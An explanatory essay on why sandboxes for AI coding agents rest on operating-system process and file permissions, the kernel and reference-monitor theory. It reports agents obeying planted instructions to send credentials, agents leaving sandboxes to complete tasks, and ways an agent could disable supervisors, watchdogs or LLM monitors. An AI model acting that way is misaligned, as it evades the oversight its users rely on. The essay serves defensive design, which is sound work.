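# Why sandboxes for AI agents rest on operating-system process and file permissions

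## Processes, permissions and what it means to trust a component

An AI agent is a language model together with the program that lets it run commands, edit files and call services. Software developers give agents whole tasks, such as finding out why a test fails and fixing the code, and often leave them to work alone. A sandbox contains the damage when this goes wrong by enforcing limits on what a running program, and every program it starts, can read, write and contact. The policy is the set of rules for which files, network destinations and operations the agent may use. A separate program, the supervisor, runs outside the sandbox, sets the limits, decides whether to allow doubtful requests and records what happens.

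Sandboxes for agents mostly rest on controls that operating systems have had for decades. Each program runs under a user's identity, which the operating system checks when the program tries to open a file. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind these controls around 1970, for machines shared by many people, some of whom might be hostile. The theory applies fairly well to agents, with the adjustment that an agent should have fewer rights than the user it works for.

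Suppose a developer, Dana, starts a coding agent in her project's directory. The agent's program sends her request and some source code to a language model, receives a command in reply, runs it, and sends the output back for the next round. The operating system treats the agent as one of Dana's programs, so by default it can read and write whatever she can, including much outside the project. *Your coding agent has your keys*, an essay on a developer's blog, lists shell start-up files containing access tokens, private SSH keys (which give access to other machines), cloud credentials and old configuration files. This access matters even if the model isn't hostile, because the model reads web pages, issue reports and package notes, and can treat a sentence planted in one of them as an instruction.

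Some products restrict these default rights. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent Codex starts with network access off and inside a sandbox enforced by the operating system, typically limited to the current workspace. Anthropic's Claude Code asks before it changes files or runs commands, and the user has to switch its sandbox on. Anthropic warns that if missing software keeps the sandbox from starting, Claude Code displays a message and runs the commands anyway, unless the user has set it to fail instead. NCC Group, a security consultancy, found similar variety across coding agents and operating systems. So "by default" refers to the operating system, which gives a program all the rights of the person who started it unless somebody deliberately restricts them.

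### Users, processes and files

A process is a running program. It consists of instructions, its own memory, and an entry in the tables of the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. That entry includes a process ID and a user ID. The process ID identifies the process, and Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* lists the requests that use it to select a target, including requests to signal or trace a process. The user ID identifies the account that the process belongs to.

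On Unix-like systems, a parent process typically starts a child by copying itself, and the child then loads a new program in place of the old one. According to Ubuntu's *credentials* manual page, the child gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and loading a new program doesn't change the real user ID. So if Dana's agent starts a shell, which starts a test runner, which starts a script, all four processes have Dana's user ID. Ordinary file permissions don't depend on whether Dana or a model chose the command.

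Each file has an owner, a group and nine mode bits. Three of the bits (read, write, execute) apply to the owner, three to members of the group and three to everybody else. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel compares the process's user ID with the file's owner. If they match, the owner's bits decide. If they differ but the process belongs to the group, the group's bits decide. Otherwise, the bits for everybody else decide. If Dana owns a key file with the mode `rw-------`, Dana's processes can read and write it, but those of other ordinary users can't.

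A file's owner can also change its permission bits. A process running as Dana can make her read-only files writable again, so marking a file read-only protects it from accidental changes but not from her own programs. Deleting or renaming a file depends mainly on write permission for the directory that holds it, so a read-only file is easy to replace if others can write to its directory. The kernel normally skips nearly all of these checks for root, the administrator account with user ID 0.

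### Why a process cannot skip the check

Mode bits would not protect files if a program could control the disk directly. The processor prevents this. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains the mechanism starting from its simplest form, a processor register that holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the size of its region. The hardware checks every memory reference against these two numbers, which confines the program to its region as long as the program cannot load new numbers into the register.

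So the design adds a single bit to the processor's state, the privileged state bit, and the instruction that loads the register works only while the bit is on. That moves the difficulty to the bit. The answer is to give an ordinary program just one way of turning it on: an instruction that in the same step hands control to the kernel, at an entry point fixed in advance. A program can gain the privilege only by giving up the choice of what runs next. (Saltzer and Schroeder's word for the privileged program is "supervisor". It corresponds to today's kernel, not to the supervisor of an agent.)

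Modern processors have replaced the pair of numbers with page tables, which map each process's memory in small blocks, but the same rule governs who may change them. The processor is in kernel mode when the privilege is on and in user mode when it is off. According to Lampson's *Protection* (1971), a program in user mode cannot operate input and output devices, set the memory protection registers or halt the machine.

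The process can then act only through a system call, a request to the kernel. It puts the request's number and arguments in agreed places and executes the entry instruction. The kernel looks up the caller's user ID in its own tables, compares it with the file's owner and mode bits, does the work or returns an error, and switches back to user mode. The process cannot supply the identity used in this check. Lampson insisted on the same property in an idealised system of processes that exchange messages, where the system attaches the sender's name to each message so that senders cannot forge it.

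A process in user mode can perform any calculation in its own memory, but it can reach a file, a device, the network or another process only through the kernel. Even processes that exchange data through shared memory need a system call to set up the sharing, though they need no further calls afterwards. This makes the kernel a good place to check access. The kernel also keeps its tables in memory that user programs cannot touch, so the hardware that separates users from one another also protects the tables used to enforce that separation.

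### Protection domains and the reference monitor

Lampson used the word "domain" for a context that gives a process certain powers. The simplest case has two domains, kernel mode and user mode. A shared machine has at least one for each user. All processes in a protection domain share the same rights, so one can interfere with another.

Lampson arranged the rights in a table, the access matrix. Each row is a domain, each column is an object such as a file, and each cell lists what that domain may do to that object. Domains also appear as columns, because one domain can hold rights over another, including the right to take rights away from it. Dana's row has "read" and "write" under her project, her SSH key and the supervisor's settings. The agent has no row of its own and uses hers, so no entry in that row can treat the two differently. Lampson had already observed that the reasons for protecting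 users from each other apply just as strongly to programs, and agents need protection to be extended to programs in this way.

A matrix only describes permissions, so something has to enforce them. The standard account of how to do this is *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders out. The panel worried about a "malicious user" who already had legitimate access and could write programs. It concluded that the defence had to be in whatever controls the execution of arbitrary programs. Dana is honest, but an agent that follows planted text and runs its own code is in much the same position as the panel's malicious user.

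The panel's proposal was the reference monitor: a check on every reference that any program makes to other programs, data or devices, against a list of what it may do. A textbook chapter, *Access Control Fundamentals*, gives the modern reading, in which the requests are system calls, the requesters are processes and users, and the objects are files and network sockets. Anderson set three conditions for any real implementation:

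- It must be tamperproof. If a program can alter the check, the check protects nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs run with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other conditions too.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works correctly in all cases.

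Anderson then applied the conditions to a real system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, which made it a reference monitor of a kind. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. If GCOS III itself is counted as the check, then the check was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyse completely. Anderson considered the success of several penetration exercises enough to show that the system was not tamper-proof.

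The exercise shows that excusing a failure to meet one condition tends to enlarge the thing that must satisfy another. The conditions also leave out a good deal. Anderson listed reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and properly working hardware as assumptions behind the reference monitor.

### Trusted is not the same as trustworthy

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy. A component belongs to the TCB if the policy would no longer hold when the component did the worst its position allows. Membership depends on the policy. A program that filters network traffic is inside the TCB for the rule "the agent may contact only these three sites", but outside it for the rule "the agent may not alter the log", as long as the program has no access to the log.

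A component is "trusted" if the system relies on it. Calling it "trustworthy" is a judgement that it deserves that reliance, which needs evidence. A kernel with an undiscovered flaw is still trusted, because all the software running on it depends on it. A spelling checker that has been carefully proved correct may be trustworthy even though no policy relies on it.

Evidence of trustworthiness is hard to get. Anderson was scathing about "tiger teams", groups of specialists who test a system by trying to break into it. A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but a failed attempt leaves it unknown whether the system is secure. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that security is a negative requirement, so establishing it would mean showing that one had anticipated every possible threat. They advised keeping protection mechanisms small and simple, because normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths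 and finding them requires line-by-line inspection.

A root of trust is a component that others rely on and that nothing else in the system guards. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, records a wide and a narrow sense of the phrase. The wide sense, used here, is a starting point that is implicitly trusted. On Dana's machine, the kernel is the root of trust for decisions about files and processes, with the processor underneath it.

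In the narrow sense, the usual one in trusted computing, roots of trust are highly reliable components with specific security functions. The Trusted Computing Group is the industry body that writes standards for security chips. Its *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?* describes a component, often a chip, that is independent of the system's software, stores cryptographic keys and begins a chain of checks when the machine starts. Such hardware can also support attestation, a signed statement about which software started. A laptop can have such a root of trust and still give Dana's agent every right that Dana has, because checking how the machine started does not limit what her programs do afterwards.

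"Trusted" is easily confused with "trustworthy". The Trusted Computing Group says a root of trust ensures that the software on a device is trustworthy. That claims too much, because a start-up check can establish that the software is a version somebody approved, but approved versions have flaws. AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian security glossary, defines the term more cautiously. Its definition, taken from the standard ISO/IEC 11889, is a component that must always behave as expected because its misbehaviour cannot be detected. The word "must" places a requirement on the people who build the component, without assuring anyone that they met it.

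### Three places for a supervisor

Under Dana's modest policy, the agent may edit her project, but it may not read her credentials, contact unapproved sites, or alter the supervisor's settings and log. Whether anything enforces this policy depends largely on where the supervisor runs. In the comparison below, the agent has no limits beyond ordinary user permissions.

| Layout | In the TCB, besides hardware and kernel | Tamperproof? | Always invoked? | Small enough? |
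|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and agent in one process | The agent, every command it starts, Dana's other programs | No | No | No |
| Two processes, one user | The supervisor, the agent and its commands, Dana's other programs | No: separate memory, shared files | No | No |
| Two processes, two users | The supervisor, Dana's other programs, privileged services and tools | Yes against the agent, if the privileged software holds | For protected files and processes, not for the network | No |

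Anderson's conditions apply to whichever check separates the agent's rights from Dana's. When both run under one user ID, the kernel still checks every request to open a file, but it checks the agent's requests against Dana's rights and allows them. The supervisor then has to enforce the separation.

According to *Your coding agent has your keys*, the program that reads web pages and repository files usually also decides whether a command needs approval. All code in a process shares the same memory, so a faulty or hostile extension loaded into that program can change the approval check directly. A command that the agent starts has its own memory, but it can still rewrite the check's settings file because it runs as the user who owns that file.

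The check also runs too early. Dana approves the text "run the tests", and the test runner then makes its own system calls, none of which pass through the approval check. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides, describes a common misunderstanding that a deny rule against one deletion command means the agent can never delete files.

The permission code may be short enough to read in an afternoon, but an analysis of this layout also has to cover everything that can alter or bypass the code, including programs the model has not written yet. The agent is inside the trusted computing base (TCB) of the policy meant to confine it, so the policy depends on the agent behaving. Permission prompts still catch honest mistakes, although people tire of them. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its internal use, so a fixed boundary could apparently replace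 most of the decisions users had been making by hand.

Running the supervisor in its own process stops the agent from overwriting the supervisor's memory with an ordinary instruction. But both processes still run as the same user, Dana, and so remain in one protection domain. The agent's commands can use Dana's legitimate rights to edit the supervisor's settings, delete its log and end its process with a signal. Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* also describes a system call for debuggers that lets one process control another and change its memory. The traditional Linux rule broadly requires only that the two processes have the same user ID. Some distributions let a process trace only its own descendants, which prevents the agent from tracing a supervisor that started it, but the agent can still change the supervisor's files and send it signals.

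The agent can also bypass the supervisor. Even if the supervisor offers to open files on the agent's behalf and refuses the forbidden ones, the agent's processes can request the same files directly from the kernel. The supervisor becomes a boundary only if the kernel gives the agent fewer rights than its user ID implies. On Linux, a process can use Landlock to give up access rights and seccomp to give up system calls before the agent's work begins. These features split one user into more than one protection domain, so the lack of a second account does not by itself rule out a boundary.

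**Two processes, two users.** The supervisor still runs under Dana's user ID, but the agent now has its own account, with write access to the project. Dana owns the supervisor's settings and log, which are in a directory that the agent's account cannot write to. If the agent tries to change them, the kernel refuses because the agent's user ID doesn't match Dana's. The same check stops the agent from signalling or tracing the supervisor. Lampson had wanted this asymmetry for debuggers, which need to control the program under test while protecting their own data from it. The agent is no longer part of the TCB, because the settings and log stay intact even if it misuses every permission its account has.

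Starting a process under another user's identity takes privilege, so the launcher is part of the trusted computing base (TCB). So are services that run as root and accept requests from the agent, and programs whose files carry the set-user-ID mark, which makes the kernel run them with the rights of the file's owner instead of the caller's. The kernel checks a file's mode bits when a process opens it, and a child process that inherits the open file can use it even if the child lacks permission to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about any design that remembers the result of an earlier check. For example, if a supervisor starts the agent without closing its log, the agent may be able to write to the log without having permission to open it.

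Ordinary user permissions also do little to restrict network access. An agent running under a new account can usually contact any site that Dana can, so that part of her policy is still unenforced. The agent can also read any file that she left readable to everybody. And if she later runs the agent's build script in her own terminal, the script runs as Dana and can access everything she can.

Even here, the condition on size is not met. Anderson considered 300,000 instructions too many, and the boundary now depends on the kernel. The Linux source code has tens of millions of lines, though any one machine uses only some of them.

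## The argument that containment must rest on something the agent cannot change

The three layouts differ mainly in whether the agent can get at the check that limits it. The reasoning behind that comparison applies to any sandbox for agents, and it has five premises:

1. The designer of a sandbox must treat the agent as possibly misled or hostile.
2. Whatever runs with certain rights can do everything those rights allow.
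3. A check that the agent's rights let it alter or skip does not bind the agent.
4. So the check must sit in a protection domain that the agent cannot write to.
5. On an ordinary computer, the kernel, backed by the processor, keeps protection domains apart.

The conclusion is that containing an agent on an ordinary computer depends on the kernel. Premise 4 follows from the earlier premises, while premise 5 is a fact about how people build computers. By this argument, the kernel is necessary for containment but not sufficient, since it enforces a badly chosen policy as reliably as a good one.

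A single rule is enough to test all this. Suppose Dana's agent also looks after a small Linux test server, where the directory `/etc` holds the system-wide settings, including the list of user accounts. An earlier job required changes there, so the agent's account still belongs to a group that can write to `/etc`. Dana now wants a rule, "never write to /etc", and she could put it in any of three places:

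- in the prompt, the standing instructions that the agent's program sends to the model
- in the agent's own program, as a few lines of code that reject any proposed command that mentions writing to `/etc`
- in the kernel, as a Landlock rule that the launcher applies before the agent starts. The agent and its child processes can then read `/etc`, but the kernel refuses to let them write there.

As long as the agent never tries to write to `/etc`, Dana can't tell the three versions apart.

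### Why assume the worst of the agent

Premise 1 is advice to the designer, so an agent that has never misbehaved doesn't refute it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, treat the language model as completely untrusted. They compare it to a user of a shared computer who might fall for a phishing message or install something malicious. The operating system has to stay secure even if that happens. They also judge, from the volume of research on attacks, that making models resistant to manipulation seems infeasible in the foreseeable future.

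Model developers can fairly object that their own safeguards already work quite well. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers that look for suspicious text or actions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that single attempts at prompt injection (planting instructions in text that the model reads) succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark. If such attempts almost never succeed against Dana's agent, a sentence in the prompt may be enough.

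But the success rate on the same benchmark rises to 5–6% for an attacker who makes 100 attempts and adapts them. (That is lower than the nearly 10% expected from 100 independent attempts at 0.1% each.) Anthropic also has an automatic mode that approves safer actions on the user's behalf. It catches about 83% of the actions that go beyond what the user wanted and lets through roughly one in six. Newer models may well do better, but an attacker can still choose how often to try. Dana might also accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad edit to her project, but not to the server's list of accounts.

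Averages also obscure the cases where these defences hardly work. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt with instructions to send credentials to an outside address, and Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. All the runs used the same prompt, so 96% isn't a general failure rate. According to Anthropic, the model's defences rely on what the user seems to want, and here the user had entered the instructions. An agent can also leave its sandbox without being hostile. Anthropic reports that Claude models have done so to complete a task, and that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid.

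Refusals and classifiers make bad actions less likely, but a sandbox designer still has to plan for them.

### What the agent's rights include

Premise 2, that a process can do everything its rights allow, is nearly a definition of a right. A process's private memory doesn't narrow those rights, as ai.engineer's *Sandboxes and Execution Isolation* points out.

The best objection is that the agent's program can contain the model by limiting its tools. A model only produces text, and the program determines what effect that text has. If the model's only tool edits files in the project, the model can't write to `/etc`, even though the process has permission to. This is a sensible way to build an agent, and it works as long as every tool is narrow.

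Dana's agent, however, has to run tests. A test can contain any code, including code the agent just wrote, so the tool that runs tests lets the agent use all the process's rights. Pirch and colleagues describe a related problem in OpenClaw-style agents, which are open-source assistants that run on the user's machine and accept add-on packages called skills. A skill can bring its own programs and may be able to replace a trusted tool with another version. The agent's program then no longer controls what its tools do.

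### Checks that reduce harm and checks that bind

Premise 3 distinguishes checks that make a bad action less likely from checks that make it impossible. Dana's sentence in the prompt only makes the action less likely, because no code enforces it. The sentence works only if the model follows it, and Pirch and colleagues note that later text can override it. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in *AgentKernel* that one successful injection can both defeat a security rule and cause the action it forbids when the rule is part of the model's input.

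The version in the agent's program is more reliable, because text on a web page doesn't change how code runs. But like Dana's approval prompts, it doesn't check the system calls that a test script makes, so the agent can bypass it. The agent can also change it if the agent's account can write to the program's files.

Pirch and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by running 16 attack scenarios, up to three times each, on four OpenClaw-style agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. A monitor attached to the kernel checked for the forbidden events, so the results didn't depend on the agents' own reports. An attempt to overwrite protected program files succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and failed against the three agents that ran with one. Attempts to change the configuration succeeded against OpenClaw and also against IronClaw, whose sandbox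 had a small gap.

The four agents differ in too many other ways for us to tell how much a sandbox adds, but the pattern is the one premise 3 predicts. The sandboxes also left much unprotected. All four agents, for example, let one user extract another user's data.

A classifier on the model developer's servers is a harder case for premise 3, because the agent's rights on Dana's server don't let it change anything on the developer's servers. But the agent can still get past the classifier, because the classifier judges a proposed command before the test script runs, and its judgment can be wrong.

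The weaker checks are still useful. Much of the trouble that agents cause is probably accidental, and these checks will catch a good deal of it because the agent has no reason to defeat them, even if it could.

### Out of the agent's reach

Premise 4 moves the check to a place where the agent can't write. Dana could instead leave the agent's rights in place, record every change, and restore the old files when something goes wrong. This would work for many mistakes in `/etc` and would obstruct the agent less than a ban. But restoring a file doesn't retrieve a password that has already left the machine. Recovery also depends on a protected domain, because the saved copies and the record of changes need protection from the agent.

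A stronger worry is that an agent can influence a check without changing it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command. A persuasive planted prompt or a tired user can get that process to run a command without the sandbox. Users approved about 93% of permission requests, which suggests that many weren't reading closely.

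Anthropic's first design for Claude Cowork, a desktop product for general office work, avoided this by running the whole agent in a virtual machine. No component outside it had authority to grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine, because a fault there made the product unusable, but kept code execution inside.

An agent can be allowed to ask for more rights as long as it can't grant them. Red Hat's version of OpenShell, an open-source sandbox for agents, works this way. When OpenShell blocks a network connection, it tells the agent which rule is missing, and the agent can propose it. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the proposal. An optional automatic mode admits low-risk proposals without human review if they pass four formal checks. Those checks are then part of the trusted computing base, because a mistake in one could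 widen the agent's access.

### Whether the boundary has to be the kernel

WebAssembly is the best counterexample to premise 5. It is an instruction format that many programming languages can compile to, and a program called a runtime executes it, often inside an ordinary process. As tianpan.co (2026) explains, code in this format has no access to files, the network or the operating system by default, and the host program must grant every function that reaches outside. Suppose Dana's agent ran all its code this way and the host granted only the project directory. The process would still have the right to write to `/etc`, but the code inside could not use that right, and the kernel's permissions would play no part in stopping it.

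So premise 5 is false if it means that only a kernel can separate two domains, but a weaker version holds. The runtime is itself a program, with files on disk and some user's rights, and the kernel stops other processes from altering it. According to ai.engineer, a WebAssembly sandbox still depends on a runtime without serious defects and on careful choice of the functions that the host grants. A kernel sandbox around the runtime limits the damage if either goes wrong.

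For Dana the practical limits probably matter more. Shells, compilers and test runners are mostly native programs, which run directly on the processor. Not every language compiles cleanly to WebAssembly, and according to tianpan.co, Python needs a special build of its interpreter that is slow to start. IronClaw runs tools in WebAssembly when it calls them directly, but not when it reaches them through a separate tool server. Pirch and colleagues warn that the protection is incomplete if a skill can reach an unrestricted shell.

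Another objection to premise 5 is that the agent can run on a different computer. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, without access to the user's files. If Dana's agent ran only in such a container, her server's `/etc` would be safe from it whatever her own kernel did.

This arrangement protects Dana's machine very well, but the remote computer has its own settings to protect, and often other customers' work. Anthropic says it put its effort for claude.ai into protecting its own infrastructure and separating customers from one another. It uses gVisor, a program that handles the container's system calls itself and passes only a restricted set of requests to the real kernel. According to ai.engineer, the system still has to rely on the host's kernel.

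Running the agent remotely also makes it less useful, as Anthropic acknowledges. If Dana gives the agent a key to her server so that it can do its job, her server's kernel again has to limit what the holder of that key can do.

Premise 5 needs a small amendment for virtual machines. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates the machine from the host. Of the six main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork's virtual machine, two work from outside its kernel, and Anthropic expects them to hold even if the agent gains full administrator rights inside. The premise should therefore cover whatever privileged software separates the agent's domain from what Dana wants to protect, leaving aside for now what protects that software. For native programs on most laptops and servers, that software is the kernel.

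### Scoring the three versions

Fahmy's *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* proposes a way to grade how firmly a sandbox enforces its limits. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over particular actions, and logging. Each layer gets a strength score from 0 to 4 for how hard it is to bypass, and another score from 0 to 3 for how finely it can distinguish between requests. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, dates the proposal to March 2026. Fahmy labels it version 1.0, pending community review.

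*Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the project's scoring guide, defines the levels of strength. The last column below applies them to Dana's rule.

| Strength | Meaning | "Never write to /etc" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing enforces the limit | In the prompt |
| 1, cooperative | The confined process can ignore, avoid or reverse the limit | In the agent's own program |
| 2, software-enforced | A separate program enforces the limit. The process can't get round it from inside, but the operator can reconfigure it | |
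| 3, kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the limit, and even the operator can't weaken it during the session | In the kernel, as a Landlock rule |
| 4, structural | The protected thing doesn't exist inside the sandbox, or hardware separates it | |

Whether the prompt belongs at 0 or 1 is debatable. The guide gives "advisory restrictions" a 1, and these could include a sentence in a prompt. But it also treats system prompts as a way to improve the agent's decisions, separate from sandboxing, so 0 seems to fit better. The check in the agent's program more clearly belongs at 1. The guide gives lists of forbidden commands that score because an agent can do the same thing with a script or a different tool.

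A score of 4 would require a different design, such as a virtual machine with its own disk and no view of the server's `/etc`. Ordinary file permissions are hard to score because the scale combines how hard a limit is to bypass with how hard it is for the operator to undo, and these can differ. If Dana removed the agent's account from the group that can write to `/etc`, the kernel would refuse the write, which the guide counts as a 3. But an administrator could add the account back at any moment, and the definition of 3 excludes limits that can be undone that way.

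The product scores need some caution. Fahmy says the project has scored 26 products, and TechRadar reports that nearly every entry is based on documentation instead of hands-on testing. Fahmy also has a stake in the results, since Sessionize's speaker profile *George Fahmy* lists him as founder and chief executive of Stakpak, whose product Warden is among those scored.

Fahmy gives Claude Code a 3 for its limits on files, which seems to conflict with the guide's own rules. The guide caps the score at 1 wherever there is a mechanism for bypassing the sandbox, and Anthropic describes one. Perhaps the score assumes that the bypass is switched off.

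Scoring each layer separately is still useful. The cloud sandbox E2B gets a 4 for isolation but a 1 for credentials, because it passes secrets to the agent in readable form. A strong boundary around the machine wouldn't protect those secrets if the agent could also send data out.

### What permissions cannot judge

Suppose Dana chooses the Landlock rule and it works perfectly. The agent writes a faulty configuration file in the project directory, where it has write permission, and Dana copies the file into `/etc` herself. The server still breaks, even though the kernel handled both steps correctly. The rule also blocks the agent if a later task requires a change in `/etc`, because the kernel checks a process's rights against the requested operation regardless of the reason for the request.

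Zou and colleagues give several examples of harm that looks normal at the operating-system level. A planted instruction in a tool's output is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. When an agent writes to a permitted file, the kernel can't detect that the content came from a false entry in the agent's long-term memory. When an agent passes a task to a second agent with wider powers, the operating system registers only one process communicating with another.

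Anthropic reports a case in which the sandbox worked as intended and data still got out. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service, so the network filter allowed that destination. The filter checked only the destination, so it let a user's files go to someone else's account on the same service. Anthropic has since added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. It also concluded that allowing an agent to contact a site means allowing it to use every function the site offers.

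Narrower permissions reduce this kind of harm, as they did there, but they can't eliminate it, because almost any useful permission has harmful uses. An agent that can edit a project, for example, can also ruin it. ai.engineer traces the problem to Lampson's 1973 paper on how a program can leak information it legitimately received. This limit on permissions is the main reason for calling the kernel necessary but not sufficient.

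### Kernel rules and checks that use context

Red Hat calls kernel isolation "Layer 0" of its defences and builds other measures on top of it, including a policy engine for network requests and "semantic guardrails" that examine the model's inputs and outputs. It argues that banks and telecommunications companies need to prove to auditors that an agent could not have accessed something, and that a probabilistic filter can't prove this. Pirch and colleagues also prioritise operating-system techniques, and regard defences against prompt injection as valid but separate.

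Red Hat, which sells the platform it describes, overstates the case when it says that a manipulated agent cannot bypass controls in the kernel, since kernels have flaws of their own. It also says that the kernel would stop an agent from reading `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts, but its example policy makes `/etc` read-only, which permits reading. The kernel enforces the policy as written, so it would allow the agent to read the file.

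Zou and colleagues want context-aware checks above the operating system's kernel. They propose AgentKernel, a layer of trusted software that, despite its name, doesn't replace that kernel. The agent can reach everything it uses, including its model, tools and stored memory, only through this layer, which also holds the agent's cryptographic identity. AgentKernel labels incoming text by origin, then runs it through filters that need progressively more computation, from pattern matching to a small language model and a detector for manipulation spread over several turns. Entries in memory also keep labels of their origin.

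Actions go through four stages:

1. Fixed rules compare the proposed action with the agent's permissions.
2. If the case is unclear or the stakes are high, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal, and it may ask a person to confirm.
3. Before a tool runs, a privileged program works out which files and network addresses the tool may use. It installs that list in the operating system's kernel, where it applies to the tool and all its child processes.
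4. Afterwards, the system compares a record of what happened with the agent's stated plan.

AgentKernel combines permissions from different sources by intersection. If *S*<sub>dev</sub> is what the agent's developer allows, *S*<sub>ops</sub> what the operator allows and *S*<sub>ctx</sub> what the current context allows, the agent's effective permissions are

*S*<sub>eff</sub> = *S*<sub>dev</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ops</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ctx</sub>

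Suppose the developer allows writing to the project, `/tmp` and `/etc`, Dana allows writing to the project and `/tmp`, and the current task needs only the project. The agent can then write only to the project. If permission from any one source were enough, the agent could also write to `/etc`, because the developer allows it.

Zou and colleagues support the design with a security analysis and a comparison with other systems, not an experiment. They acknowledge that the trusted part isn't small, and that the scheme fails if the agent keeps another route to its tools or files. They describe the third stage as pausing a process that breaks the rules. Pausing a process after it has written to `/etc` would be weaker than refusing the write, and only refusal supports their claim that even a malicious tool cannot go beyond its list.

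Zou and colleagues disagree with Red Hat mostly over what agents currently lack. Red Hat stresses a firm boundary, while Zou and colleagues stress an understanding of what the agent is doing inside it. But Zou and colleagues also call enforcement by the operating system the "ultimate backstop" and assume in their analysis that the host's kernel is sound, and Red Hat includes checks on meaning in its upper layers.

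A language model that judges other agents' actions can be misled, but under the intersection rule it can only narrow an agent's rights. If it misjudges a request from Dana's agent, it may block something harmless or let through something harmful that the other rules already allow, but it can't give the agent permission to write to `/etc`.

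## The regress: what protects the protector

The Landlock rule that keeps Dana's agent from writing to `/etc` depends on the launcher that applies it and the kernel that enforces it, both of which run on the same server. If the agent could change either, it could write to `/etc`. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a supervisor's controls are only as strong as the isolation between the supervisor and the agent. So the supervisor needs protection, and so does whatever protects it.

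This leads to a regress if two statements are true:

1. A guard contains the agent only if something keeps the agent from disabling that guard.
2. Only another guard can do this.

Suppose a system has *n* guards, and you trace from any guard to the one that protects it, and so on. Within *n* moves, you reach either a guard that nothing protects or one you have already visited. If nothing protects the last guard, the agent can disable it, then the guard that relied on it, and so on back to the first, so no finite line of guards is enough.

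A designer must then keep adding guards forever, arrange them in a circle so that each protects another, or reject statement 2 and stop at a component that needs no further guard.

Every guard takes some memory and processor time, so nobody can build an endless series of them, and real chains are short. On many Linux machines, a program called systemd runs as process 1, starts the system's services and restarts those that hang. According to Dell's *Using Systemd for Automated System Recovery*, a hardware timer does the same job for systemd. Lennart Poettering, systemd's co-creator, explains that systemd writes to the timer at half the configured interval. If the writes stop, the timer restarts the machine.

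Dell also explains the flaw in an earlier arrangement, where a separate program wrote to the timer and could lock up while the rest of the system was working. A hardware timer is a sensible end to this chain because it is simple and doesn't share the software's faults. But it only detects missed writes, so it would never go off if an agent took over process 1 and kept writing on schedule.

### Two watchdogs under one user

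The circle looks more promising. Suppose the agent on Dana's laptop and two small watchdog programs, A and B, all run under her user ID. A restarts the supervisor if it stops, and A and B restart each other.

This works well against accidents. If each watchdog is down 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are down together only 0.01% of the time. Adding a third watchdog would reduce that to 0.0001%.

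This arrangement doesn't work against the agent. According to the Linux manual's *kill(2)* page, an unprivileged process may signal another if the sender's real or effective user ID matches the target's real or saved one. The agent and both watchdogs have Dana's ID, so the agent may stop A and B. It can stop both at once, because a single system call can signal every process that the caller has permission to signal, apart from process 1. The restarts also depend on program files that Dana's account can change.

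A hundred watchdogs would be no better. Multiplying the probabilities made sense only because the failures had unrelated causes, and here the agent can stop every watchdog the same way, by using Dana's rights. The kernel's rule compares user IDs, however many watchdogs there are.

Some arrangements in which AI systems watch each other have the same weakness. In experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts for part of a task, inherit their parent's permissions (*Ring-0 by Default*). If one sub-agent has the job of watching another, the two are in much the same position as A and B. The experiments also showed that a permission monitor based on a language model received text that the agent controlled, which gives the agent a way to influence the monitor without stopping it. The separation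 is even weaker in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, where the policy engine shares a process boundary with the agents it guards against, according to Zou and colleagues.

Now suppose Dana moves B to its own account and stores B's files where only that account can write. The kernel then rejects the agent's signals to B, as in the earlier layout with two users. The agent can still stop A, and although B can ask a privileged launcher to restart it, A isn't running between each stop and the restart. Dana would do better to move the supervisor to B's account as well and drop A.

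A never helped to protect B from the agent. The kernel blocks the agent's signal to B because the two have different rights, and it would do so whether or not A existed. The protection is therefore no longer circular, and it ultimately depends on the kernel.

A designer can also make disabling the guard pointless by making the agent depend on it. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) describes a guard that must approve every consequential action. The paper calls this guard a kernel, but it is a separate process, not the operating system's kernel. The agent refuses to start without the guard and stops taking consequential actions if the guard stays unreachable.

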